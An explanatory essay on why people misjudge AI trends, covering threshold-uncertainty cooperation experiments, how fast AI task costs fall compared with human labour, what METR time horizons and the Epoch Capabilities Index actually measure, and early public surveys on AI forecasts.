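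An expensive chip costs its buyer €0.95 after the €0.05 comes back. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in a range of 10 chips, one more chip cuts the risk of losing €15 by 10 percentage points, which is worth €1.50. In a range of 20 chips, it is worth €0.75. In theory, cooperation can hold in ranges of up to about 15.8 chips (15 ÷ 0.95) and should collapse in wider ones.

| Where the threshold could be | Value to the buyer of one more chip within the range | Groups certain to avoid the loss |
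|---|---|---|
| exactly 150 | (no range) | 8 of 10 |
| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | 4 of 10 |
| 140 to 160 | €0.75 | 0 of 10 |
| 135 to 165 | €0.50 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | 0 of 10 |

Six of the 145-to-155 groups were not certain to avoid the loss, but each still had at least a 30% chance of avoiding it. When the range was five chips wider at each end, this was no longer true. The researchers had told the students the range, so the students were neither ignoring the threshold nor mistaken about where it lay. They reacted to the uncertainty much as the theory predicted for people who look after their own money. In the pair's 2012 paper, *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, uncertainty about the size of the loss did not damage cooperation.

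Later games mostly produced similar results. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025), 240 people played over ten rounds. When the threshold was known to be $120, 90% of groups contributed enough. When it could be anything from $0 to $240, only 30% of groups reached $120. Telling groups halfway through that it lay between $108 and $132 raised the figure to 70%, although with ten groups in each condition, the improvement could have been due to chance. A vaguer warning, of $84 to $156, had almost no effect.

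The pattern has exceptions. The same three researchers ran a larger experiment with 750 people, reported in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, and found no reliable effect of uncertainty when the threshold averaged 100 tokens. They did find an effect when the threshold averaged 150 tokens and was harder to reach. In earlier games, groups also contributed more when the threshold was uncertain than when there was none.

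These games couldn't test whether people forget that thresholds exist, because players read about one in the instructions. Nobody tells the pond's owner that the fish will suffocate when the plant covers half the water, and a company that uses AI seldom knows in advance how good a model must be before it changes the business. People who haven't been told about a threshold may behave worse than the players did.

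### "It still makes mistakes"

Suppose a lawyer tests each new AI model on the same long contract and will use the first one that makes no more than two errors. Five successive models make 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 errors. If she records only whether each was good enough, she writes no, no, no, yes, yes.

After the third model she might reasonably feel that nothing has changed, and after the fourth she might tell her colleagues about a breakthrough, even though the errors halved every time. She may also miss the improvement from the fourth model to the fifth, because both get a "yes". Unlike the lake's visitors, she is right that something changed abruptly, because she started using AI that week, but she would be wrong to think the models had changed just as abruptly.

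The AI researcher Julian Schrittwieser accused commentators of the first of these errors in *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again* (September 2025). He argued that people see that AI can write programs and design websites but still often makes mistakes, and conclude that it will never do such work as well as people or will have only a minor impact. He compared this to the first weeks of COVID-19, when politicians and journalists treated a pandemic as a remote possibility long after the growth in cases had made it obvious.

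This is commentary by Schrittwieser, who didn't survey anyone or run an experiment, and who worked for Anthropic, which sells AI models. He may also have misread some of the people he criticised, since "It still makes mistakes" can be either a forecast or a correct description of a model that isn't yet reliable enough for a particular job.

But his argument has held up well so far as a warning about forecasts. Time horizons rose from a little over two hours when he wrote to as much as 27 hours by November 2026. Anyone who had concluded from the errors of 2025 that AI would never complete a full day's programming task was proved wrong within 14 months.

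Some tasks do stay out of reach while the overall trend rises, sometimes for years. A trend such as METR's summarises many tasks, and the obstacle to a particular one may be something the trend doesn't measure, like the missing context in Epoch AI's example of email. There is also a long wait between an AI succeeding at a task half the time and doing it dependably. A person who said in 2025 that AI wouldn't take over her job soon may have fully understood the trend and known more about the job than Schrittwieser did.

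You can often tell the two cases apart with a finer measure than pass or fail, such as the number of errors. If a model still fails the lawyer's test but makes half as many errors as the previous model, "not yet" is the natural reading. If several generations of models have made the same number of errors while scores on other tests kept rising, there is better reason to suspect an obstacle that will remain even if the trend continues.

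Even a flat record can mislead, however, as GPT-3's did on the word-meaning test before PaLM beat chance.

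## When AI work becomes cheaper than human work

A model that is good enough for a job may still cost more than the person who does it now. The date it becomes cheaper is a crossing point like the one in the pond example, except that the AI's cost is falling to the threshold instead of growing to it. To estimate that date, you need the AI's current cost, the person's cost, and how fast the AI's cost is falling. The rate of decline is the easiest to get wrong, because published rates often measure different things.

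### Tokens, scores and finished tasks

AI companies usually charge by the token, a unit of text about the size of a short word. The cost of a task therefore depends on how many tokens it uses as well as the price per token.

The cost of a given level of performance is what it costs to reach a fixed result, such as 75% on a particular exam. The cost of a finished task is everything a buyer pays for one piece of usable work, including failed attempts and the time people spend checking.

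Suppose one model costs $2 per million tokens and uses 10 million tokens on a task, while another costs $10 per million and uses 1 million. The second model's tokens cost five times as much, but it does the task for $10 instead of $20. The research company AlphaSense saw a similar pattern when it tried several models on 246 financial-analysis tasks. According to the newsletter The Signal, GPT-5.6 Sol cost twice as much per output token as the Chinese model Kimi K3, but it did better work at about 13% lower total cost. Opus 4.8 also did better work than Kimi K3, at roughly half the total cost.

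OpenAI and Anthropic have both encouraged customers to compare models by cost per task. Longport's *OpenAI and Anthropic Launch New Metric* points out that this helps the companies defend their high prices. It is still the right comparison for a buyer.

In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) calculated price trends for 2025 to 2026 in several ways from the same public data. The prices of models already on sale fell by about 10% a year, while prices adjusted for model quality fell by about 52% a year. The price per completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models increased the number of tokens used per task faster than token prices fell.

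The first figure is so low because companies rarely cut the price of an existing model and instead release a better one. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) found that the price of a fixed level of capability fell by 71% a year, while the average price buyers paid per token fell by only 17% because they spent part of the saving on better models.

### How fast a fixed result gets cheaper

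For the latest Epoch AI estimate, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) calculated the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games such as chess. That cost fell about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. It fell 7- to 10-fold a year on games and 16- to 19-fold on mathematics.

A clear example is GPQA Diamond, a PhD-level multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% at an average cost of about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for about 0.04 cents a question, a roughly 725-fold drop in cost.

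Costs fall fastest when a result is new. Roodman and Bye found that they fell 66% a quarter at first (75-fold a year) and 32% a quarter two years later (4.7-fold a year). If the decline slows evenly between those rates, a new result becomes roughly 30 to 40 times cheaper in its first year and only eight or nine times cheaper in its second. A forecaster who extends the first year's rate will therefore predict that later crossings below human cost will happen sooner than they do.

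Other estimates are mostly lower. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the price of reaching a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. On GPQA Diamond, the rate ranged from 1.7-fold a year for the lowest scores to 31-fold for the highest. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, the estimate was 4.7-fold a year, but there was too little data to rule out no fall at all.

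In early 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions was falling 40-fold a year, with a range of 9- to 900-fold across results. The figure still circulates, but it was based on the price per token, so it missed the extra tokens that reasoning models use. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) acknowledges this and adds that the estimate was probably unusually vulnerable to models having seen the test questions in training.

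The table shows what each rate would do to a price of $100.

| What is priced | Estimate | Price after one year |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens from a model already on sale | Zhu | $90 |
| Tokens, adjusted for quality | Zhu | $48 |
| Tokens, at fixed capability | *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* | $29 |
| A fixed benchmark score | Gundlach and colleagues | $10 to $20 |
| A fixed benchmark score | Roodman and Bye | $8 |
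| The best available score | Gundlach and colleagues | $300 to $1,800 |

Estimates of how fast AI prices fall differ partly because they describe different buyers. The steepest estimates describe someone who always switches to the cheapest model that reaches a given score. When Gundlach and colleagues included every model instead of only the best bargains, the estimated price decline on GPQA Diamond slowed from 5.3-fold to 3.8-fold a year.

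Benchmarks may also exaggerate the fall in price. Companies often train small, cheap models on the output of large ones, and Epoch AI warns that such models tend to do better on benchmarks than in real use. When Zhu left out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training, the ranking of the models barely changed, but the estimated yearly price change moved by a factor of about 1.6. The estimated rate of decline is therefore much less certain than the ranking.

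### Why bills rise while prices fall

The last row of the table goes up because people keep wanting the best result, which takes more and more computing to reach. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, the price of running a model falls 10-fold, but improving the score by 1% takes 100 times as much computing, so the new record costs 10 times as much as the old one.

OpenAI's o3 is an early case. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reported its results on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles designed to test how models handle unfamiliar problems. The model scored 75.7% within a $10,000 budget for the test and 87.5% when OpenAI spent far more. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the expensive version cost about $3,000 per task. ARC Prize now plots scores against cost per task, so readers can see when a higher score came from a bigger budget.

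A result can get cheaper even when the price per token rises. Epoch AI found that reaching about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, took around 43 million output tokens with a model from April 2025 and 5 million with one from December 2025. The cost fell only about threefold, so the newer model's tokens were nearly three times as expensive.

Many users didn't notice how many tokens they used until they had to pay for them. In June 2026 GitHub replaced its count of "premium requests" for Copilot, its programming assistant, with charges based on tokens. In Visual Studio Magazine's *Slammed by Copilot Usage-Based Billing on Day 1* (2026), a journalist describes using up most of his monthly allowance on the first day and facing a $180 bill for June. Copilot had malfunctioned that day, so his bill isn't typical, but fixed subscriptions had hidden this kind of cost from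 users.

Lower prices also make more work worth doing. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* (August 2026) found that the cost per task of a given level of ability fell to about a thirtieth of what it had been a year earlier. It also argues that cheaper AI leads people to spend more on it. A company that used to have AI check 100 contracts a month might now have it check every contract the company has ever signed, so its total bill would be a poor guide to the price of checking each one.

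### Does the cost grow with the length of the task?

A longer task takes more tokens, so it costs more to do with AI. The important comparison is with the cost of a person, which also grows with the length of the task, and if both costs double, the point at which AI becomes cheaper doesn't move.

Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* found moderate evidence that the leading models METR tested were costing more per hour of human work replaced as their time horizons grew. If so, a forecast based only on time horizons would be too early, because models would become able to do long tasks before they could do them affordably.

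Epoch AI objected that Ord compared only models that were the best available when they came out, so his figures leave out how much cheaper the same ability becomes later. The method can also overstate the hourly cost. Suppose a model reaches a two-hour time horizon only if testers allow $12 a task. Dividing $12 by two hours gives $6 an hour, but the model may spend only $1 on an ordinary two-hour task and use the full $12 only on the eight-hour tasks it occasionally completes, which raise its time horizon.

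Budgets affect what models can do. METR (2026) explains that a single score summarizes a model's performance well when the model stops improving beyond a fairly low level of spending, but less well when it keeps improving with every extra dollar. A time horizon measured with a generous budget therefore shows the length of task a model can manage, but not necessarily the length a customer would pay for.

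Failed attempts also make costs grow with task length. *Agent economics*, a rough model from February 2026, combines Ord's constant failure rate with the cost of running agents. In this model, an agent's cost per success grows exponentially with task length, while a person's cost grows only in proportion to it.

Suppose an agent costs 1/32 as much per attempt as a person and has a time horizon of two hours. On a ten-hour task it succeeds once in 32 attempts on average, so the agent and the person cost the same per completed task. On longer tasks, the person is cheaper. Making the agent 10 times cheaper raises this break-even length from 10 hours to less than 17, while doubling its time horizon raises it to 20.

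This implies that lower prices do little to raise the limit, which depends almost entirely on reliability. But that result depends on the constant failure rate. With the falling rate that Ord now thinks typical (k = 0.6), the limit starts at about 29 hours, and the tenfold price cut raises it to about 68, slightly more than doubling the time horizon would. Both versions also assume that recognising the one good attempt costs nothing.

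### Working out the crossing

Suppose an AI finishes a task for $2,000, including the cost of failed attempts, and a person does it for $200. If the AI's cost falls tenfold a year, it will match the person's in 12 months, and if it falls fortyfold a year, in about 7.5 months. Quadrupling the factor by which the cost falls each year shortens the wait by less than half, because the wait depends on the logarithm of that factor.

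Now add $50 for a person to check each result. The AI's own cost has to fall to $150, not $200, before the total matches the person's:

months to crossing = 12 × log(AI cost now ÷ (human cost − checking cost)) ÷ log(yearly factor of decline)

With a tenfold decline, AI work becomes cheaper than human work after about 13.5 months, only six weeks later than it would without checking. The delay grows quickly as the cost of checking approaches the cost of the person's work.

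| Checking cost per task | 5-fold fall a year | 10-fold | 13-fold | 40-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17 months | 12 | 11 | 7.5 |
| $50 | 19 | 13.5 | 12 | 8.4 |
| $100 | 22 | 16 | 14 | 9.7 |
| $150 | 28 | 19 | 17 | 12 |
| $190 | 40 | 28 | 25 | 17 |
| $200 or more | never | never | never | never |

In the last row, even free AI would be no cheaper than the person. This can happen when a reviewer has to redo an analysis to check it. A faster fall in AI prices won't help, but cheaper checking will. If a company cuts the cost of checking from $200 to $150, the tenfold case changes from "never" to 19 months.

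A percentage trend is misleading when part of the cost is fixed. This is the $50 case over three years.

| | AI | Checking | Total | Fall in total over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | $2,000 | $50 | $2,050 | |
| After 1 year | $200 | $50 | $250 | 88% |
| After 2 years | $20 | $50 | $70 | 72% |
| After 3 years | $2 | $50 | $52 | 26% |

The AI's cost falls by 90% every year. In the first year the total cost falls almost as fast, because the AI accounts for nearly all of it. By the third year most of the total is the cost of checking, and a reader who applied the 90% drop to the total of $70 would expect it to fall to $7, when it would fall only to $52.

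### A larger project

Fixed human costs also matter in large projects. Suppose a company uses AI agents to rewrite a large program in another language. One engineer supervises them for three and a half months, and the AI costs $120,000. Without AI, the work would take a five-person team one year.

If an engineer costs $200,000 a year, the supervisor's time adds about $58,000 to the AI bill, for a total of nearly $180,000. The team of five would cost $1 million, so the AI version is far cheaper on these assumptions, and it would still be cheaper if the AI bill were several times larger. If the AI's price fell tenfold, the total would drop only to about $70,000, because the supervisor's time would cost the same.

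The example leaves out the cost of checking the new program. A rewrite is unusually easy to check, because the old program shows what the new one should do.

The creator of Bun, a program for running JavaScript, used AI agents to rewrite it in the programming language Rust. Willison (2026) calls Bun's existing tests a crucial factor. The tests were written in a different language from Bun itself, so the agents could use them to check whether the new version behaved like the old one. A company without such tests would have to write them first or pay people to check more of the work.

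### After the lines cross

In the $50 case, the AI and the person cost the same at 13.5 months, so a company that switches then saves nothing on its first task. Six months later, it saves about $100 per task. If it had to spend $10,000 on software and training first, it would need about 100 tasks at that rate to recover the money. A company that does the task ten times a year might reasonably wait.

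Companies also have to switch models to benefit from falling prices, because the price of an existing model barely changes. They should test each new model on their own work. Some prices rise. According to The Signal, when Google launched Gemini 3.7 Flash in August 2026, it had already announced that the price would double in January 2027. If an AI's price doubles, a tenfold yearly fall in prices takes another 3.6 months to offset the increase.

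A buyer may lose access to an AI model. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* mentions that Fable, the model used for the rewrite, was later unavailable because of US export controls. Companies that expect such interruptions may keep people who can do the work, which reduces the savings from using AI.

Some work also needs much higher reliability than a model has when it first becomes cheap. Many other programs depend on Microsoft's .NET software, and when GitHub's coding agent appeared in May 2025, Microsoft first ran an experiment to see whether the agent could contribute to .NET at all.

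AI can also lower the cost of human work. If an employee uses AI to halve the time she spends on the $200 task, AI working alone has to cost less than $100. With $50 of checking and a tenfold fall, the point at which AI becomes cheaper moves from 13.5 months to 19. Cheaper AI can therefore make the employee more worth keeping for a while, and someone who compares AI with an unassisted worker would forecast her replacement too early.

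## What the vertical axis of an AI progress chart measures

Everyone agrees what it means for the cost of a task to halve, because cost is measured in dollars. Ability has no such unit, so anyone who charts AI progress has to choose one for the vertical axis. That choice can decide whether the line looks straight or bends sharply upward.

Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) reported that, according to METR, AI gets "twice as good" roughly every seven months. METR had found that the time horizon, the length of task that models complete half the time, doubles at that rate. Whether AI also becomes twice as good depends on how METR calculates the time horizon.

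### How METR builds a time horizon

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes how METR measures people, and then models, on the 228 software tasks behind its chart as of May 2026. A typical task is to write a particular function or train a classifier. It comes with written instructions and a program that marks the result as a success or a failure.

METR timed software engineers on each task, usually over about four attempts, and took the geometric mean of the successful times. The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid timings, sometimes because too few people succeeded, and it used an expert's estimate instead.

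Each AI model then attempted the tasks alone, several times each. METR recorded whether each attempt succeeded and ignored how long the model took. Finally, it fitted a logistic curve to the results:

odds of success = (time horizon ÷ task length)^s

The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so odds of 1 mean a 50% chance. The number s sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR looks for the time horizon and the s that best match the model's record. This is the curve for a model with a time horizon of one hour and an s of 1:

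| Time the task takes a person | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 4 | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 2 | 67% |
| 1 hour | 1 | 50% |
| 2 hours | 1/2 | 33% |
| 4 hours | 1/4 | 20% |
| 8 hours | 1/8 | 11% |

METR uses a model's release date only to place the model on the chart after this calculation, so the method doesn't force the points to follow an exponential trend.

A model with a one-hour horizon can do many one-hour tasks nearly every time and others almost never, so its 50% chance of success is easy to misunderstand as an even chance on every attempt. Nguyen and Fithian found that when a model attempted the same task repeatedly, all its attempts ended the same way 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. Paying for another attempt will therefore help less than it would if each attempt had an independent 50% chance.

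METR's original estimate of a doubling every seven months means growth of about 3.3-fold a year. After METR revised its tasks in January 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the faster trend, put recent growth at about tenfold a year, or one doubling every 3.6 months. The post forecast that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of spending on computing. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were still improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

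### What its author says it doesn't mean

In January 2026, one of the time-horizon paper's main authors published a list of corrections because he thought many people overstated how precise the numbers were and drew conclusions the evidence didn't fully support.

A time horizon describes the task and not how long the model works alone. Models usually finish much sooner than a person would.

The number is also imprecise. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top of that range is about 11 times the bottom, or three and a half doublings, which is about a year of progress at the current pace. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise because models tend to do well or badly on the same tasks, but the author still saw little reason to care whether a new model was 10% or 20% above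 the last one.

Errors in the human times affect the doubling time much less than they affect any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous blogger's reanalysis, allowed for uncertainty in those times. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people moved them by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. If every horizon is 40% too short, correcting them all moves the line up on a logarithmic axis without changing its slope.

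An error that grows with task length would change the slope of the trend line. For example, if stronger engineers tended to take on the hardest tasks and finished them in half the time ordinary professionals would need, the measured horizons of recent models would be half their true length, while those of older models would be correct. True growth would then be faster than METR's estimate. ErnestScribbler had no data to test this. Most of METR's longer tasks also lacked human timings, so errors in the expert estimates of their length could distort the recent trend in either direction.

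Horizons differ greatly between kinds of work. METR found that horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, but horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. For making coffee in the real world, a METR researcher estimated Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon at about two minutes. A headline that leaves out "software" may therefore be wrong by several years of progress.

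Doubling a model's time horizon doesn't double how much work it takes over. Suppose a programmer steps in ten times during a project, for six minutes each time. With a better model she might step in only five times, but the mistakes are subtler and take ten minutes each to sort out, so she saves only ten minutes out of sixty. As horizons rose from around one hour to five, METR's studies of software developers went from finding that AI slowed them down by about 20% to finding, with many caveats, that it sped them up by about 20%.

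### One record, two shapes

The other widely used chart of AI progress plots Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in November that Claude Fable 5.2 had set the index's record of 174. The index rises in a nearly straight line, with a steeper stretch since 2024, whereas time horizons plotted in hours curve upward ever more steeply.

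In August 2026 the researcher Gregory Lewis argued that the two charts are essentially the same picture with different vertical axes, and that neither axis measures capability itself.

His argument rests on an old distinction between kinds of scale. Length in metres is a ratio scale, where equal gaps mean equal amounts and zero means none, so one plank can be twice as long as another. Temperature in Celsius is only an interval scale. Going from 10° to 20° is as much warming as going from 20° to 30°, but 20° isn't twice as hot as 10°, because the ratio changes in Fahrenheit, where the same temperatures are 68° and 50°. Finishing positions in a race are a weaker scale still, because they give only the order of the runners, not the gaps between them.

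To call progress steady or accelerating, you need at least an interval scale. "Twice as capable" needs a ratio scale.

The ECI's zero is arbitrary, so it can't support ratios. Lewis notes that Epoch AI once scored GPT-5 at 2.7 and now scores it at 150, only because it changed the units. Whether the gaps mean anything depends on the formula:

benchmark score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates good models from bad ones. When a is 1, a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%, a model one unit better scores 73%, and one two units better scores 88%. The formula therefore treats the step from 50% to 73% as the same increase in capability as the step from 73% to 88%. This is an assumption, and other formulas that fit the scores about as well would space the models differently.

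Lewis also replaced each model's ECI with its rank among all the models. Rank and ECI had a correlation of about 0.97, so the chart looked much the same. But rank rises whenever a company releases a slightly better model, and it would rise faster if companies released models more often. A straight line on such a chart is therefore poor evidence that ability grows by equal amounts.

Epoch AI has since improved the index. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a method with better-justified estimates of uncertainty, which help show whether a model at 174 really beats one at 170. That is a separate question from whether four points are worth as much at 170 as they were at 130.

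### Are hours any better?

Lewis argues that time horizons have the same problem, even though hours have a true zero and equal gaps, because they measure how long tasks take people, and that time grows explosively with difficulty. METR's own engineers were about ten times as fast as outside engineers on tasks taken from METR's code, but hardly anyone would conclude that they were ten times as capable.

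In one analysis of METR's tasks, each extra 6 percentage points of success went with about one doubling of the time horizon. A model that completes 52% of the tasks instead of 46% therefore has a modestly higher success rate but about twice the time horizon.

Hours do not measure capability directly. One set of METR estimates gives Opus 4.5 a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 a horizon of 719. If hours were a direct measure, the 426-minute gain between these neighbouring versions would be a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5.

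Nguyen and Fithian's work is a good test of the argument because they estimated each model's ability from its successes and failures, without converting that ability into hours. When they stretched and shifted these ability scores to fit METR's logarithmic chart, the two sets of numbers were almost identical (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match). So Lewis is right that METR's chart is very close to a chart of test scores with its axis labeled in hours.

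The match happened because the difficulty of software tasks for AI rises roughly with the logarithm of the time people need to do them. This relationship fails elsewhere. METR found little connection between human time and AI success in understanding videos, and Mertens and colleagues found little across a broad range of office work. Where the connection holds, the hours add information that scores alone don't provide.

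Even in software, difficulty doesn't rise evenly with task length. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier for a model than the next tenfold step, from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both steps are the same height on METR's chart.

### Which claims survive

Suppose a company releases four models, six months apart, with horizons of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours. Someone else scores the same models on an index that starts at 100 and adds 10 points each time the horizon doubles.

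| Claim | Time horizon | Index |
|---|---|---|
| The fourth model is the best | Yes | Yes |
| Models passed the 4-hour mark with the third release | Yes (4 hours) | Yes (120 points) |
| Gain from each release | 1, 2, then 4 hours | 10 points every time |
| The fourth model compared with the first | 8 times | 1.3 times |

The top two claims hold on any axis that keeps the models in the same order. Any crossing point that has already happened, such as the month when a model first did a particular job well enough to keep, also holds because it depends on a concrete test and a calendar. "Twice as capable" does not hold on every such axis, and neither does "progress is getting faster" if it means capability in general. "The length of software task that models complete half the time has doubled" is valid, within METR's error bars, because it is about tasks.

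The choice of axis matters more for future crossing points. If the index keeps rising by 10 points every six months, the models will reach 32 hours in a year, after two more doublings. If the horizon instead keeps rising by 4 hours every six months, they will take three years. The argument for the shorter forecast is that equal percentage steps have fit the past record far better than equal hourly steps, which requires no theory of what capability is.

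Claims of acceleration need care for the same reason. Lewis suspects that the tests themselves caused part of the speed-up that both charts show from 2024. METR's suite combined many tiny software tasks with longer ones. A long task takes many steps, so a small gain in ability raises the success rate quickly once models reach the longer tasks. The ECI's newer benchmarks lean towards mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models do best. Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive.

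In November 2026, METR estimated that benchmark scores at Anthropic had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the interval for the wider estimate as roughly 1.3 to 3. Such a figure assumes that a point gained in 2026 is worth as much as one gained in 2024. METR had other evidence too, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how much of the conclusion depends on the index.

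A measure with a natural unit, such as hours of work, would be more informative. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers had eight hours to make a training program run faster, using either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, assigned at random. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the other group got in eight, so the 1.8-fold speed-up can be read directly as hours of human work saved. However, this is only one pilot on one task.

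### Tidy tasks and a ruler that runs out

Much of the argument over METR's chart is about its tasks rather than its scales. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how engineers and businesspeople widely share the chart, often suggesting that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. METR's tasks are limited evidence for that conclusion because they are self-contained and well defined, they require no knowledge of an organisation's history, and a program can mark them.

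Automatic marking is the hardest of these to avoid. METR's researcher pointed out that AI companies can train their models on anything a program can grade, so a benchmark of gradable tasks will tend to overstate the models' abilities unless its tasks are more realistic than the companies' own training exercises. Naam makes a similar complaint about selection. His figures imply that in early autumn 2026, models at OpenAI could do about 12 minutes' worth of real internal work at an 80% success rate, while a benchmark-based estimate for the best models was 26.7 hours. He got the 26.7 hours by converting ECI scores into time horizons, the kind of conversion Lewis warns about, so the existence of a large gap is more certain than the exact ratio.

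Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

METR has responded by adding longer and more open-ended work to its tests in a November update, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the change and wasn't surprised by the results.

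Task length is a separate problem. METR's researcher wrote in January 2026 that the suite had too few tasks longer than two hours for testing future models. If a model succeeds on 15 of the 20 longest tasks, all eight hours long, a curve with an s of 1 puts its horizon at 24 hours. With 17 successes, the horizon would be 45 hours. Two more successes nearly double the estimate, though nobody has tested the model on tasks that long. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, April 2026) suggested that the most famous chart in AI might soon be obsolete.

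A model's time horizon can fall when its results improve. When Lewis edited the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every short task it had failed, its time horizon fell by about 25%. Removing failures on easy tasks makes the fitted curve steeper, so it drops to 50% success at a shorter task length.

New tasks fix this for a while, but timing people on week-long projects is slow and expensive. *BRIDGE* (2026) proposes predicting human completion times from models' results instead of running a new study for each benchmark. That would be quicker, but the hours on the axis would then depend partly on the results of the models being measured.

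### Disputing the curve or disputing the ruler

The choice of axis can affect which curve seems to fit. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's data up to November 2025. The curve matched the horizons far better than METR's exponential did, and its inflection point, after which growth slows, had already passed on 6 June 2025.

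Ge and colleagues measured the fit in ordinary time, so missing a four-hour horizon by 20% counted as an error of 48 minutes, while missing a four-minute horizon by 20% counted as less than one minute. The last few models therefore dominated the result. METR fits its trend to the logarithm of the horizon, where both misses count equally. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two fits aren't directly comparable and that their curve has more adjustable numbers. They wanted to show that the data could not rule out a plateau, which was a reasonable point in February 2026.

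The curve's predictions have not held up well. An S-curve of this kind levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. The best models in June 2025 had horizons of one and a half to just over two hours, which implies a ceiling of three to five hours. METR later put Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. Ge and colleagues also fitted a model with separate curves for basic and reasoning ability, and its last inflection point was 6 June 2026. METR's update five months after that date still showed some capabilities improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America.

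Ge and colleagues understood compounding but disputed the trend. Lewis accepts the trend in time horizons but denies that it shows capability growing exponentially. Neither has exponential growth bias, although both might appear to if a survey asked them only "Is AI progress exponential?"

Asking for a forecast in hours can show why someone calls AI progress merely steady. Suppose the best models have a 10-hour time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months, and she has to estimate the horizon in a year. If she answers about 100 hours, she agrees with METR's arithmetic but objects to the word "exponential" because she distrusts the units. If she answers 30 because she expects the gains from reinforcement learning to run out, she disagrees about the trend, and next year's models will help settle the dispute. She has underestimated exponential growth only if she accepts that the doublings will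 continue and still answers 15.

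## How well the public and forecasters have predicted AI progress

To test whether people misjudge AI trends, researchers have to ask them for dates or numbers and compare the answers with what happens. Few experiments do this. The most direct are six that Nathan Meikle ran for his doctoral dissertation, *Unaware or Unaccepting* (2018), in which he paid Americans 10 to 30 cents to answer short online surveys. He expected them to underestimate AI because of exponential growth bias and motivated reasoning, the tendency to reach the conclusions one would like to be true.

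### Dating past events to the future

In September 2017, Meikle asked 213 people in which year computers or robots would be able to do each of 12 tasks, or had already done it. He judged that computers had already done four of them.

| Task | Median answer | Year computers did it | Answered "never" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat a person at matching images | 2020 | 2015 | 10% |
| Identify types of cancer in patients | 2030 | 2016 | 15% |
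| Beat a professional poker player | 2020 | 2017 | 7% |
| Scan legal documents for errors | 2020 | 2017 | 5% |

Most people put all four in the future, but they may not have misjudged the rate of progress. Someone who hadn't heard that the program Libratus had beaten four poker professionals earlier that year would name a later date even if she could calculate compound growth perfectly. The cancer date is also doubtful. Meikle's evidence seems to be a 2016 television report in which IBM's Watson suggested the same treatments as doctors, which is a different task.

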